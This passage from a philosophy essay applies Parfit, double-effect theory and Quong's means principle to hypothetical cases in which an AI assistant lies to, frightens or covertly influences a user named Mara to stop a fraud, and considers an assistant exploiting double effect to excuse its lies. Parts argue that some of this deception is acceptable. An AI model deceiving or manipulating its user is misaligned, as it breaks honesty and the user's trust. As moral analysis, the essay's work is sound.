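Parfit takes the word "merely" more literally than the others do. He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever methods give the best data, regardless of the pain they cause. The other uses only painless methods, although she knows they are less effective. Both use their animals, but the second scientist doesn't use them merely as means, because concern for their well-being restricts what she does to them. In general, we don't treat someone merely as a means if a moral belief or concern governs our treatment of them in some relevant and significant way.

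The belief needn't be correct. Bandits once held up Parfit's mother's boat on a Chinese river. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Parfit thinks the bandits may well have acted wrongly but didn't treat her merely as a means.

It also matters what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. If the first scientist happens to run a painless experiment, she is still treating her animals merely as means, because she would have hurt them for a slightly better result. Similarly, if the assistant would have told Mara any story that stopped the payment, including one about her grandson being in hospital, it treats her merely as a means, even if the story it happens to tell is much milder. It doesn't treat her merely as a means if it would have given up the more effective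 story to spare her that distress, even at the risk of losing the money. Whether an AI system can have moral beliefs or concerns is debatable, but its developers could at least test whether it holds back in this way.

A little concern for the person being used may not be enough. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013), a blog post on his later book *On What Matters*, explains that Parfit came to think it wrong to treat people merely as means "or to come close to doing that", since one could care about a person only very slightly. Parfit thinks someone who crushes your toe to save another person's life doesn't come close if he would let himself die rather than crush a second toe. The assistant can't show its concern by dying for Mara, but it can accept a lower chance of success for her sake. If it would accept a much lower one, it doesn't use her merely as a means in Scare or in Relay on Parfit's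 test.

Many philosophers will think this is too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a false promiser who wouldn't deceive the lender if the loss would bankrupt him. Kant would surely still say that the promiser uses the lender merely as a means, but on Parfit's approach he apparently doesn't. Similarly, if the fraudsters had built the hostile system to leave every victim half of their savings, out of a scruple like the bandits', then on Parfit's approach it would not be using Mara merely as a means while it took $20,000 from her.

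Parfit's account of what kind of moral concern would be sufficient makes the worry worse. He holds that we don't treat people merely as means if we would treat them only in ways to which they could rationally consent, and that a person could rationally consent to die so that several others live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient to save five others might then not be treating him merely as a means, even if the patient is begging for his life. Kleingeld adds that Kant never says we may kill, steal or make false promises whenever the victim could rationally consent.

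Parfit can reply that he isn't excusing the surgeon. He thinks an act can be wrong even if it treats no one merely as a means, as the bandits' robbery may have been. He also thinks that treating someone merely as a means isn't always wrong. A gangster who regards a coffee seller as no more than a vending machine, and would rob her if it were worth the trouble, has the wrong attitude to her but does nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee. A caring assistant passes Parfit's test because of its attitude to Mara, and that leaves open whether it may lie to her.

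Parfit proposes that it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless harming them is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not too great given how good the aim is. This principle leaves out the word "merely" and, unlike the means principle, treats harm we inflict by using someone the same as other harm. In Scare, the fear doesn't seem too great, but frightening Mara may not be the only way to save her money, since an honest warning might also work.

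## Double effect: harm intended as a means and harm foreseen as a side effect

Parfit's principle gives a week of fear the same weight whether the assistant frightens Mara on purpose or by accident, but the doctrine of double effect treats the two cases differently. People usually credit Thomas Aquinas with the doctrine because he argued that someone may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life. Modern versions hold that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good.

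### The conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a typical statement from 1949 by Joseph Mangan. A person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

(a) the action itself is good or at least indifferent;

(b) the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;

(c) the bad effect is not what produces the good one;

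(d) there is a proportionately serious reason to allow the bad effect.

Plausible versions of double effect also require the person acting to keep the bad effect as small as possible. Michael Walzer argues that the person must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to do so.

The usual example compares two bomber pilots. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the blast will kill some civilians nearby. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Even if both are certain to kill the same number of people, many believe that the tactical bomber may go ahead and the terror bomber may not. The tactical bomber would be glad to find no civilians near the target, but the terror bomber would then have to bomb somewhere else, because his plan depends on killing them.

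Crossfire resembles tactical bombing, because Mara's error does nothing to disconnect the hostile system. A mistaken belief about maintenance is also a minor harm compared with losing $40,000. Condition (a) is harder to meet, because the notice is a lie, and anyone who thinks that all lies are wrong in themselves, including lies to a fraudster's software, will reject Crossfire. Everyone else can accept it with some provisos. The assistant should use a channel that Mara doesn't read if it can find one, even if that channel is slightly less reliable, and it should tell her the truth once the hostile system is gone. If it knew that the notice would make her miss the deadline to pay for an operation, it could not excuse itself by calling her mistake a side effect.

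Scare and Relay fail condition (c), because in both cases Mara's false belief saves her money. Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine never allow a bad means to a good end, so they would presumably prohibit Relay even if it saved Mara's life. That is hard to accept when the bad means is a false belief about her bank's paperwork. Secular versions require only a stronger justification for harm caused as a means than for equal harm caused as a side effect, and premise (4) follows them.

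### What the assistant can say it intended

The assistant might reply that it intended only for Mara to keep her money, not for her to be deceived. As it stands, this reply states the end and leaves out the means. A man who kills an enemy he suspects of plotting against him could also say that he intended only to secure his own future. If the doctrine allowed this excuse, it would hardly condemn anything.

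But the assistant could borrow a cleverer reply from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. He pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the government surrenders. If they all came back to life after the war, his plan would still have worked. Similarly, the assistant needs Mara to believe that investors lost their homes, but it doesn't need that belief to be false. If some investors had lost their homes without the assistant knowing, the story would have worked just as well. In Relay, a real audit would have been even more convenient than an invented one. So the assistant could say that it intended Mara to have the belief and only foresaw that the belief would be false.

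Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the general worry that an agent who seems to have intended a bad effect may have intended only a neutral effect closely connected to it, and merely foreseen the bad one. The problem is especially serious for lies, because liars need people to believe what they say but seldom need it to be false. It is harder to claim that the fear in Scare is only foreseen, since the fear is what stops the payment.

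In Philippa Foot's example of the problem, a fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water rises behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". One could answer that an effect counts as intended if it is close enough to what the agent was aiming at, but Foot saw that it would be hard to say how close is close enough.

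McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, shows that the closeness answer also causes trouble in cases of self-defence. If your only defence against a murderer is a flame-thrower at close range, followers of Aquinas want to say that you may use it, intending to stop him and only foreseeing his death. But his death is as close to your stopping him as the civilians' deaths are to their seeming dead. So if closeness means that the terror bomber intends the civilians' deaths, it seems to mean that you intend the murderer's death too.

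The connection between the means and the harm is even closer in Mara's case, because she can't believe an invented story without being wrong, whereas civilians might survive a bombing in a deep shelter. It would be odd if a doctrine about harmful means didn't apply here.

### Quinn's repair and McMahan's revision

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to save the doctrine without using the idea of closeness. He lets agents describe their intentions as narrowly as they like. He calls harmful agency direct if the agent deliberately involves the victim in something in order to further a purpose through that involvement, and the involvement contributes to the victim's harm. Otherwise, he calls it indirect. Quinn thinks harm by direct agency is harder to justify because it also presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

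The terror bomber intends his bombs to hit the civilians, and that is what kills them, so it doesn't matter whether he intends their deaths. In Scare and Relay, the assistant intends Mara to believe what it tells her, and whatever harm there is in being deceived comes from her believing it. In Crossfire, the assistant doesn't intend any effect on her. Quinn's distinction therefore sorts these cases as we would expect, without any argument about whether the assistant intended the falsehood.

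The distinction works less well in some cases. One of the counterexamples in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) involves a lie. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, but Sam is sitting there. To get Sam to leave, Jack invents a story about music at the coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on his way there. By Quinn's definition, this is harmful direct agency, although Jack only wanted Sam out of the room. The problem remains even if Jack foresaw the accident. His act might then be very wrong, but Sam's death would still not be part of his plan, so he would resemble the tactical bomber more than the terror bomber. A similar problem arises in Scare. If Mara is so worried about her home that she pays a solicitor she doesn't need, the bill does nothing to stop the transfer, but Quinn's definition would group it with the harms that do.

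Fischer and colleagues also object that the definition depends on luck. A terror bomber who aims at a school but hits a hospital may still get the surrender she wanted. Her agency counts as indirect because what she intended for her victims never happened, even though missing the school is no reason to think better of her.

Quinn's distinction also covers too much, as he realised. A summons for jury duty involves someone in the court's plans and restricts her liberty, but it is not wrong. He therefore proposes that intention makes an act worse only if the act would violate a right whatever the agent's intentions. McMahan replies with a case in which you ask your rich uncle to go out in the rain and close your car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of lightning, and lightning kills him. In a second version, you send him out because you hope lightning will kill him and you will inherit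 his money. Asking him to close the windows violates no right in either version, so Quinn has to treat the two alike, although the second seems much worse.

This problem matters for lies because, as McMahan notes, people commonly recognise a right not to be lied to, which only intentional deception can violate. Quinn's solution seems to leave no room for such a right, because on his account the right must exist independently of the agent's intention, and the intention then strengthens it.

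Suppose also that the assistant says nothing to Mara about the fraud, because it wants her to go on chatting so that investigators can trace the hostile system. If she has no right to a warning, Quinn's version of the doctrine gives no special reason to object to the assistant's silence. McMahan describes a parallel case in which a passer-by could save an accident victim, but notices his donor card and leaves him to die so that two of her friends can have his organs. Even if the victim had no right to her help, because giving first aid would have been risky for her, it seems particularly bad to withhold it so that her friends can have his organs.

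McMahan's own version keeps Quinn's idea of involving the victim but changes how it connects to the harm. An act is potentially harmful direct agency if the agent means to affect or involve a person in a plan and strictly intends an effect on them that meets one of three descriptions:

(i) the effect is itself bad for the person;

(ii) the agent believes that the same effect, described in another way, is bad for the person;

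(iii) the agent believes that the effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause the person significant harm or a high probability of it.

The assistant's cleverer reply fails under (ii). The assistant intends Mara to believe in the audit, and it knows that this belief can also be described as an error. If being in error is bad for her, intending the belief is as bad as intending the error. Mara's fear in Scare falls under (i), and the solicitor's bill falls under (iii) only if it was large and the assistant expected it. Since the definition refers to what agents intend and believe, it applies to a terror bomber even if he misses.

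Dislodge is harder to condemn on this version, because the assistant intends only to weaken a belief Mara is better off without. Weakening it harms her only if covert interference with her mind is bad for her in itself. Someone who accepts a right to mental integrity might therefore do better with Quinn's version, which requires a right as well as a harm but at least makes the right relevant.

McMahan deals with jury duty by listing what he calls nullifiers, facts that cancel the usual importance of intention. It can be all right to intend a harm to someone who has a duty to bear it, has consented to it, or is not morally innocent, such as a murderous attacker. Mara is innocent, so if premise (3) is true, no nullifier applies to her in Scare or Relay.

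The list looks incomplete. A parent might throw a child out of a burning building because the fall is less dangerous than the fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the parent intends to impose a risk of death on the child as a means of lowering the child's overall risk, so double effect can't explain why this is permissible. The child is innocent, hasn't consented and has no duty to be thrown out of a window. Either the benefit is large enough to outweigh the special objection to harming someone as a means, or that objection is weaker when the harm is for the person's own sake.

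### Removing an obstacle and profiting from a person

The cave and the terror bombing are both cases of direct agency, but they differ in what the agents get from their victims. The people in the cave would be better off if the fat man had never come with them. The terror bomber would have no way of frightening the government if there were no civilians. Quinn calls direct agency "eliminative" when it removes an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents, and "opportunistic" when the agent benefits from the victim's presence. Opportunistic agency seems worse, and some philosophers use the contrast to explain why we may kill an innocent threat but not a bystander.

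To tell harm intended as a means from harm foreseen as a side effect, we can ask whether the agent would have achieved their goal just as well if the victim had not been there. The question makes little sense for Mara as a whole, because without her the assistant would have nobody to protect, but we can ask it about the part of her that the assistant acts on.

The assistant gains nothing from Mara's belief about the profits, and it would have had no reason to interfere if the hostile system had never planted that belief. In this respect, Dislodge is eliminative. It is even easier to defend than the usual examples, because the obstacle is a belief that an attacker put in Mara's mind, whereas the man in the cave is himself the obstacle.

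The harmful part of Dislodge is the covert weakening of a belief, and that part is eliminative, even though the plan also relies on Mara's trust and caution. Dislodge works because she trusts the assistant enough to read its replies, and because her own caution takes over once the belief is weaker. Relying on her trust doesn't make the act opportunistic. The dynamite in the cave also works only because human bodies are breakable, and if relying on any feature of a victim made an act opportunistic, hardly any act would be eliminative. The assistant also leaves her caution unchanged and doesn't turn it to a new purpose. Dislodge still counts as using her on Kerstein's definition.

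Relay is opportunistic. The hostile system would be suspicious if the assistant told it about an audit, but it believes the claim from Mara because she believes it. The assistant is using her credibility, and without her it would have nobody to carry the message. The plan works this way even though it also saves her money. Decoy is even more clearly opportunistic, because it uses her to protect strangers.

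Scare is the hard case. It seems eliminative because the assistant removes an obstacle to Mara's safety, her own decision to pay. But the assistant removes it by using her fear of losing her home. She had that fear long before she met the fraudsters, and the assistant would have lacked this way to stop her if she had been renting a room and didn't care about houses.

A man is about to walk onto a bridge that will collapse. You could stop him by grabbing his arm or by shouting that his daughter is lying hurt behind him. Both remove the same obstacle to saving him, his intention to cross. But the shout relies on his love for his daughter and wouldn't stop a man without children, while grabbing his arm doesn't rely on anything he cares about. Scare is like the shout. Freezing Mara's account for a day would be more like grabbing his arm, although it might be wrong for other reasons.

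The accurate warning also draws on Mara's fears, so drawing on them can't be wrong by itself. But the distress the warning causes is part of understanding her situation, whereas Scare depends on a baseless fear. Scare therefore works opportunistically, even though it removes an obstacle. If the distinction matters, Scare is harder to justify than Dislodge and belongs closer to Relay.

### Whether intentions affect what one may do

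All this assumes that an agent's intentions can make an act wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon deny this. They think an agent's intentions matter when we judge the agent, but that what the agent may do depends on other things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the criticism, intending a harm doesn't make an otherwise permissible action impermissible, though it can explain what was wrong with the agent's reasoning.

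Suppose two assistants post the same maintenance notice in the same channel. The first wants to disconnect the hostile system and foresees that Mara will be misled. The second wants to mislead Mara, because its developers profit when she is confused and asks it for help, and it foresees that the hostile system will be disconnected. The effects are identical. If Mara's daughter could stop either notice from appearing, it seems she should let both through, since each saves the $40,000, though she would have good reason to get rid of the second assistant afterwards.

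In *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Reibetanz (1998) makes a related objection to Quinn's explanation of why intended harm is worse. Some actions that seem permissible, and that the doctrine is supposed to permit, can be done for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable. If those reasons make any action wrong, the doctrine can't permit these actions. Frugé (2018) rejects the possible defence that an action is permissible as long as someone could perform it with a good intention, arguing that we have no grounds for prioritizing possible good intentions over possible bad ones.

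One reply to Thomson and Scanlon is that, in the uncle case, most people feel the nephew who hopes for lightning does something much worse than the nephew who ignores it. McMahan says the difference in intention seems to transform the morality of the action. A critic can answer that this confuses the person with the act. The greedy nephew is a horrible person, but he has only asked his uncle to close some car windows, and the uncle has no more reason to refuse him than to refuse the innocent nephew. If there is a deadlock here, it is because people's reactions to the person and to the act are hard to separate.

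The defender has a better reply in the case of lying. McMahan describes the right not to be lied to as a right against intentional deception only. If you say something true to your sister on a train and a stranger misunderstands it, you haven't lied to the stranger, even if you foresaw the misunderstanding. The intention to deceive is part of what makes an act a lie to a particular person. So in Crossfire the assistant doesn't lie to Mara unless it means to deceive her. In Scare it does mean to deceive her, so it lies to her. For rights of this kind, what an agent may do depends partly on what it intends.

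The critic could accept that and reply that it concerns what a lie is and doesn't support a general rule about harm. That seems right, but in Mara's case the objection needs only the narrower point. Scare and Crossfire also differ in much more than intention. The assistant sends different messages through different channels, and the messages save her in different ways. Even if Thomson and Scanlon are right about the two assistants with the same notice, Scare could be worse than Crossfire because of how it works.

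### What an AI system could intend

So far, we have stipulated the assistant's intentions as part of the story. To judge whether a real system intends a harm, we could examine at least three things: its plan, its designers' aims, and the causal role that the harm plays.

An AI assistant's plan is the closest thing it has to a human intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats the necessary steps of a robot's plan as intended, because the robot could change its actions to skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway. We can use this as a test. If the assistant would have kept quiet had Mara already believed, from some other source, that investors had lost their homes, then it intended her to have that belief. In Crossfire, the assistant would have to post the notice even if Mara already believed there was maintenance, because her belief was never a step in the plan. Developers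 could run the assistant hundreds of times with small changes to Mara's situation, which nobody can do with a pilot.

The assistant's behaviour over time would also be evidence of what it intends. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Cohen and Levesque in describing intention as choice with commitment. Agents track whether their attempts succeed, but they need not intend every side effect they expect. An assistant that makes its story more frightening each time Mara stays calm is tracking her fear. It would have no reason to check whether she had believed the maintenance notice.

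Some systems have no plan that anyone can find. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), researchers disagree about what counts as a system reasoning or planning about the effects of its behaviour, and the world models of language models are often implicit and hard to access. An assistant might only have learned in training that certain phrases stop payments. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even a system that learns from rewards without planning could count as having intentions. On the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward might take the place of wanting, and training makes the actions that earn it more likely. The paper acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

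Definitions taken from law carry a different risk. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) includes the legal idea of oblique intent, which covers side effects that were extremely likely to follow from the agent's action. Mara's error in Crossfire was almost certain, so the assistant obliquely intended it. A developer who used oblique intent to implement double effect would therefore erase the difference between Crossfire and Scare. The idea may still be sensible for courts, which don't want people to escape blame for harms they knew they would cause.

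If a system's intentions are so hard to establish, we might look instead at the intentions of the people who built it. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, points out that under our moral framework, who may harm whom depends on rights and duties, which people have and artificial agents lack. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* maintains that talk of a system's intent doesn't absolve its designers of responsibility.

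But the developers' aims are too general to settle whether the assistant uses Mara. They may have wanted users to keep their savings and never thought about invented homes or audits. On this test, every lie the assistant discovers for itself would be a side effect of their design. So would the lies told by the fraudsters' system, if the fraudsters rewarded it for each deposit and took no interest in what it said. Yet their victims' false beliefs are clearly not just a side effect of the fraud.

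Another difficulty arises if developers write double effect into the assistant's instructions and let it judge its own intentions. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) contains a constitution for a "deontological agent" under which intending harm as a means is impermissible, while harm foreseen as a side effect is potentially permissible. An assistant with that rule could reason that it intended only a belief that homes had been lost, and merely foresaw that the belief would be false. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that AI systems committed to standard deontological theories, which restrict what agents may do even for good ends, need not be especially safe. Much depends on how a system understands notions such as harm and coercion, and we can't rely on it to correct itself by common sense, as people usually do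 when a principle has terrible implications. In an online comment, D'Alessandro agrees that powerful AI systems would be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering". McMahan's clause (ii) blocks the excuse about false belief, but only if the assistant accepts that a false belief is bad for the person who has it.

The remaining option is to ignore intentions and ask only whether the harm helps cause the benefit. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) lists as separate conditions that the agent doesn't intend the harm and that it doesn't use the harm to achieve the benefit. We could drop the first condition and read the second as purely causal. On that reading, if Mara's false belief helps to save her money, the assistant used that belief, whether or not it intended the harm.

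This also protects the test from a bias in the people applying it. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that we are more likely to call a result intentional if we disapprove of it. People may say that a man who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower meant the workman to die, but not say the same of someone who diverts it to save five lives. A reader who dislikes Relay might be too quick to see a bad intention there.

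But it can be misleading to look only at what the harm actually caused. Suppose that in Crossfire the hostile system ignores the notice until Mara happens to mention it, and then reconnects to the dead address. Her false belief helped to save her, but only by luck, and it would be strange to say that the assistant used her. If the story in Scare terrifies her and she pays anyway, her fear has achieved nothing, but she can still complain that the assistant tried to use it. It is better to ask what role the harm could be expected to play, given the evidence available when the assistant acted. By that test, Crossfire is acceptable despite the accident, while Scare still counts as use when it fails.

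The expected-role test gives the same result for the two assistants that post the same notice, which Thomson and Scanlon should welcome. It also gives the same result for the two nephews, so anyone who is sure the greedy one acts wrongly will think the test leaves something out. For an AI assistant, this drawback seems tolerable. If developers found that their system was hoping for lightning when it mentioned the car windows, they would presumably retrain it without first settling whether it had been allowed to mention them.

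## The means principle as a rule about rights

If we can judge a plan by the role a harm is likely to play in it, perhaps we can leave intentions out of the means principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the objection to harmful use separately from the objection to intended harm, and someone can accept the first objection without the second.

Walen's *Wrongdoing Without Motives* (2013) gives a reason to reject what he calls the subjective reading of the means principle, on which I use you if my plans treat you as a tool. Suppose a bystander turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Most people think she may do this, but she does it only because she hates the one. On the subjective reading, she seems at least as bad as someone who topples a heavy man onto the track to stop the trolley, since that person at least wants to save lives. Walen finds this implausible.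 He thinks the hateful bystander deserves blame, but that she could have justified the death she causes.

On the objective reading, I use you if you play the causal role of a means to whatever good might justify my act. Walen sees a problem here too, and quotes Scanlon's remark that being causally necessary "has no intrinsic moral significance". If one of the assistant's plans works by affecting Mara's mind and another doesn't, we still need to know why that difference matters. Quong and Walen both answer that whether it matters depends on what belongs to her.

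### Quong's formulation

Quong, in *The morality of defensive force* (2020), defends a principle against harmfully using other people's bodies or rightful property unless they have a duty to permit the use or have waived their claims against it. *The Scope of the Means Principle*, a paper from a symposium on the book, quotes his full formulation. It amounts to saying that an act is wrong if:

(a) it harms someone in the pursuit of an objective;

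(b) it involves using that person's body, or something else over which they have a rightful prior claim;

(c) they have no duty to suffer the harm and haven't consented to it.

Condition (a) explains why Mara may use the bank clerk, who isn't harmed. It is harder to apply to Mara herself. If harming her means leaving her worse off overall, the assistant doesn't harm her in Scare or Relay, and the principle doesn't apply to either case. If any setback counts as a harm, even one that brings her a larger benefit, her week of fear is a harm, and so is her false belief about the audit, provided that being wrong is bad for her.

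The word "prior" in (b) means we have to settle what belongs to people before we can tell whether anyone has used them. Quong illustrates this with two people, Albert and Betty, who are drowning in the open ocean. In one version, Albert outswims Betty to a piece of driftwood that can support only one of them. In the other, he steals her life jacket. Betty drowns either way, but only the theft seems wrong, because the jacket was hers. Quong thinks that justice gives each of us a fair share of the world to control, and that the whole point of that control is to stop other people from treating the usefulness of our things as a reason to take them.

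That would answer Scanlon, as long as Mara's mind is hers in the way the jacket is Betty's. The right to mental integrity that Douglas defends might help, but he limits it to influences that bypass reasons, so it fits Dislodge better than the lies. In Relay, the assistant arguably uses something else of Mara's, her word, and people do seem to have a claim over that. If I forge your signature on a letter, I wrong you even if the letter does you good.

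Condition (c) makes exceptions for duty and consent but not for benefit to the person used. In the driftwood and life jacket cases, one person's interests conflict with another's, so we can't infer from them what to think when the use harms and saves the same person. Taken literally, the formulation prohibits harmfully using Mara for her own good, just as it prohibits harmfully using her for the good of strangers.

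### Whether the plan would work without her

According to Quong's test, an agent uses a person as a means if the act couldn't succeed in the absence of that person and their rightful property. The test works well for trolley cases. Turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, but toppling the heavy man saves them only because his body stops the trolley.

Whether Mara is used as a means depends on how we describe the aim. If the aim is to save her, even Crossfire counts as using her, because without her there would be nobody to save. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient uses the patient. The patient hasn't consented and has no duty to undergo surgery, so if a cut counts as a harm, the principle wrongly prohibits the operation.

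Suppose instead that the aim is to stop the hostile system, and that the system is still connected and looking for money but Mara is not there. Crossfire works as before. Relay fails, because there is nobody the hostile system would believe who could pass on the news of the audit. So Relay uses her and Crossfire doesn't, as we would expect. Decoy also fails without her, and redescribing its aim makes little difference, because the people it protects are strangers.

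In Scare and Dislodge, the assistant doesn't stop the hostile system but only keeps it from getting Mara's $40,000. If she and her savings had never existed, the fraudsters wouldn't have got that money either, so the assistant's aim would be met without her. The act itself would still fail, because a story can't frighten someone who isn't there. But if that made the act a use of her, then a person who shoots someone falling on top of them would also be using the falling person, since otherwise the shot would hit nothing. Quong can't accept this, because he thinks we may kill some innocent threats in self-defence but may not use them. According to *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015), he once explained this by the contrast between eliminative and opportunistic agency. So the test has to be whether the aim would be met without the person, and by that test the assistant uses Mara in neither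 Scare nor Dislodge.

This seems right about the planted belief in Dislodge but wrong about Scare, because the test removes all of Mara at once. Since Quong's formulation covers the various things a person has a claim over, we could remove only the part of her that the assistant acts on, as we did to distinguish eliminative from opportunistic agency. The test would then count Scare and Relay as use, but not Dislodge or Crossfire.

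The revised test's answers for Relay and Crossfire also stay the same whether the aim is described as saving Mara or as stopping the hostile system. This matters if an assistant has to check its own plans, because it could otherwise choose whichever description permits the plan. But the revised test differs from the one Quong proposed, and it helps only if a person can have a rightful claim over her fears and habits.

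### Using someone by doing nothing

Ramakrishnan (2016), in *Treating People as Tools*, objected to the test with a case called Room. Waldo has enough medicine to save five patients, or to save Archibald, who has a worse strain of the virus and needs the entire supply. Archibald's legs are holding a door open, and if he were absent, Waldo couldn't reach the five to save them. By Quong's test, Waldo would therefore be using Archibald if he saved the five. Yet it seems perfectly all right for Waldo to treat them.

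Quong replies that Waldo fails to save Archibald but doesn't harm him, and that the means principle covers failures to save only when the victim has a right to rescue or to the resources. *The Scope of the Means Principle* points out that Waldo would violate the principle by saving the five if he were Archibald's bodyguard and had sworn to protect him.

Mara's assistant looks a lot like a bodyguard, and this matters if it keeps quiet about the fraud to help the investigators. If a stranger's assistant happened to notice the scam, Mara might have no right to a warning from it, at least when its silence could protect many other people. Without such a right, Quong's principle wouldn't apply. But if the company that sells Mara her own assistant promised that it would alert her to fraud, she does have a right to a warning, and the assistant violates the principle if it stays silent in order to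 use her as bait.

It doesn't follow that the assistant must do whatever protects Mara. If honest warnings fail and the assistant refuses to lie, she loses her savings and may feel that it has let her down. But her loss doesn't help achieve any of the assistant's aims, so the assistant has not used her as a means.

*The Scope of the Means Principle* objects to this reply much as McMahan objected to Quinn with the case of the donor card. In Icy Trolley, a trolley is about to paralyse five people. Billy has slipped on the ice and is sliding into its path, where his body would slow it down enough to save them. Sarah could easily catch him, but she lets him slide so that the five will be safe. This seems as bad as pushing him. But on Quong's view, letting him slide violates the means principle only if Billy has a right to be rescued that doesn't depend on Sarah using him.

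It is hard to see where Billy would get such a right. In a companion case, one trolley is heading for the five and another for Timmy, and Sarah can stop only one. She may save the five, and the paper argues that she doesn't override any right of Timmy's in doing so. She owes him no compensation. We may also save five people instead of four, but we may not kill four to save five, so slightly larger numbers can defeat a claim to rescue but not a right against harm. If the needs of the five cancel Timmy's right to rescue, they should cancel Billy's too. The only relevant difference is that Billy's body would save the five. The paper concludes that the means principle helps to determine what rights people have.

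If this is correct, Mara can object to being used as bait even without the pledge. Anyone who could easily have warned her but kept quiet to keep her conversation useful treats her as Sarah treats Billy. The pledge gives her an additional complaint, that a promise to her was broken. I may owe a stranger less help than her bodyguard does, but that hardly entitles me to watch someone defraud her because it suits my investigation.

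The paper also uses omissions to argue that intentions matter after all. In Costly Icy Trolley, Sarah would lose her arm if she caught Billy, which is more than she has to give up for him. If she holds back to keep her arm, she does nothing wrong. But suppose she is willing to lose the arm and reaches out, then sees the five and holds back so that his body will save them. According to the paper, she now obviously acts wrongly, although her behavior and Billy's injury are the same.

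An assistant could be in a similar position if it could convince Mara only by revealing another user's private messages. If it stays silent to protect that user's privacy, she has little to complain about. If it was about to reveal the messages and then stopped because she was useful as bait, she again seems to have a complaint. Someone who agrees with Walen about the hateful bystander could answer that staying silent in the second case shows a worse attitude to Mara but doesn't deny her anything she had a right to. The paper doesn't present its argument as conclusive, and acknowledges that theories which require a bad intention have difficult cases too.

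### When the tool belongs to the victim

Quong's principle protects property as well as bodies, which creates a problem for Crossfire. In another case from the symposium paper, a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people and towards Barry, but only by using Barry's wrench, which is lying nearby. Many people think she may do this. Quong's principle prohibits it, because she couldn't save the five without using Barry's property.

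The paper then adds a third track. Fifteen people are in danger, and the bystander can either use Barry's wrench to send the trolley towards Barry or use a tree branch that nobody owns to send it towards three other people. If it is permissible to kill one person as a side effect of saving five, it is presumably permissible to kill three as a side effect of saving fifteen. So Quong's principle permits the bystander to save the fifteen only by killing three people, even though killing one would have been enough.

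Suppose the channel in Crossfire is a noticeboard in Mara's own account. The assistant uses her property to post the notice, and the notice misleads her. If her error counts as a harm, Crossfire becomes a harmful use of her. If the assistant could instead post the notice in a public channel, where it would mislead three strangers but not Mara, Quong's principle would favour the public channel. But it seems much more reasonable to mislead only Mara, who benefits.

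Quong could reply that she gave the assistant access to the account. That may be enough if she only has to waive her claim against the use. It isn't enough if she has to consent to the harm, as the full formulation requires, because she never agreed to be misled.

The paper has a more general complaint about including property. When Barry buys a wrench, he makes himself safer and makes it permissible to kill three strangers in his place. People who can afford more tools would get more of this protection, and poorer people's safety would depend on what the rich decided to buy. The paper notes that the complaint doesn't apply to our bodies, since we all have roughly the same amount of body and little control over how much. We can say much the same about minds. So a defender of the objection could drop Mara's account from the principle and still include her beliefs and fears, which are what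 premise (2) is about.

### A finer line than absence

Room and Icy Trolley have the same structure under Quong's test, since in both the five would be lost without the one. *The Scope of the Means Principle* concludes that we need a finer causal distinction between them, and cites Ramakrishnan's attempt to provide one.

One way to draw the line is to ask whether what happens to the victim produces the benefit. The collision that paralyses Billy also slows the trolley. Archibald's death from the virus doesn't hold the door open, and his legs would hold it open just as well if someone cured him.

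By this standard, Relay belongs with Icy Trolley, because the assistant defeats the hostile system by misleading Mara. We can also change Crossfire to resemble Room. Suppose the hostile system looks for maintenance notices only while it is chatting with Mara. The assistant waits for a chat to begin and then posts the notice, which misleads them both. Without Mara the defence would fail, so by Quong's test the assistant uses her. But she seems to have no more reason to complain than in the original Crossfire. The finer distinction gives the right result here, because her error still contributes nothing to the defence.

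*The Scope of the Means Principle* also attributes to Ramakrishnan an explanation of why Billy keeps his right to be rescued. The five can be saved only by using Billy's body, which weakens their claims to be saved, so those claims no longer defeat his. This explanation applies easily to Decoy, where the other victims have a claim to help, but a weaker one if the help consists in using Mara.

Relay is a much less clear case, since Mara is in the position of both Billy and the five. We would have to say that her claim to protection from the fraud is weaker because the protection works by using her. But the claims of the five are weaker because Billy is someone else, whose body isn't there for their benefit. Mara's word is her own, and the fact that it can save her money hardly seems a reason to give less weight to her need for protection.

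### Walen's toolkit

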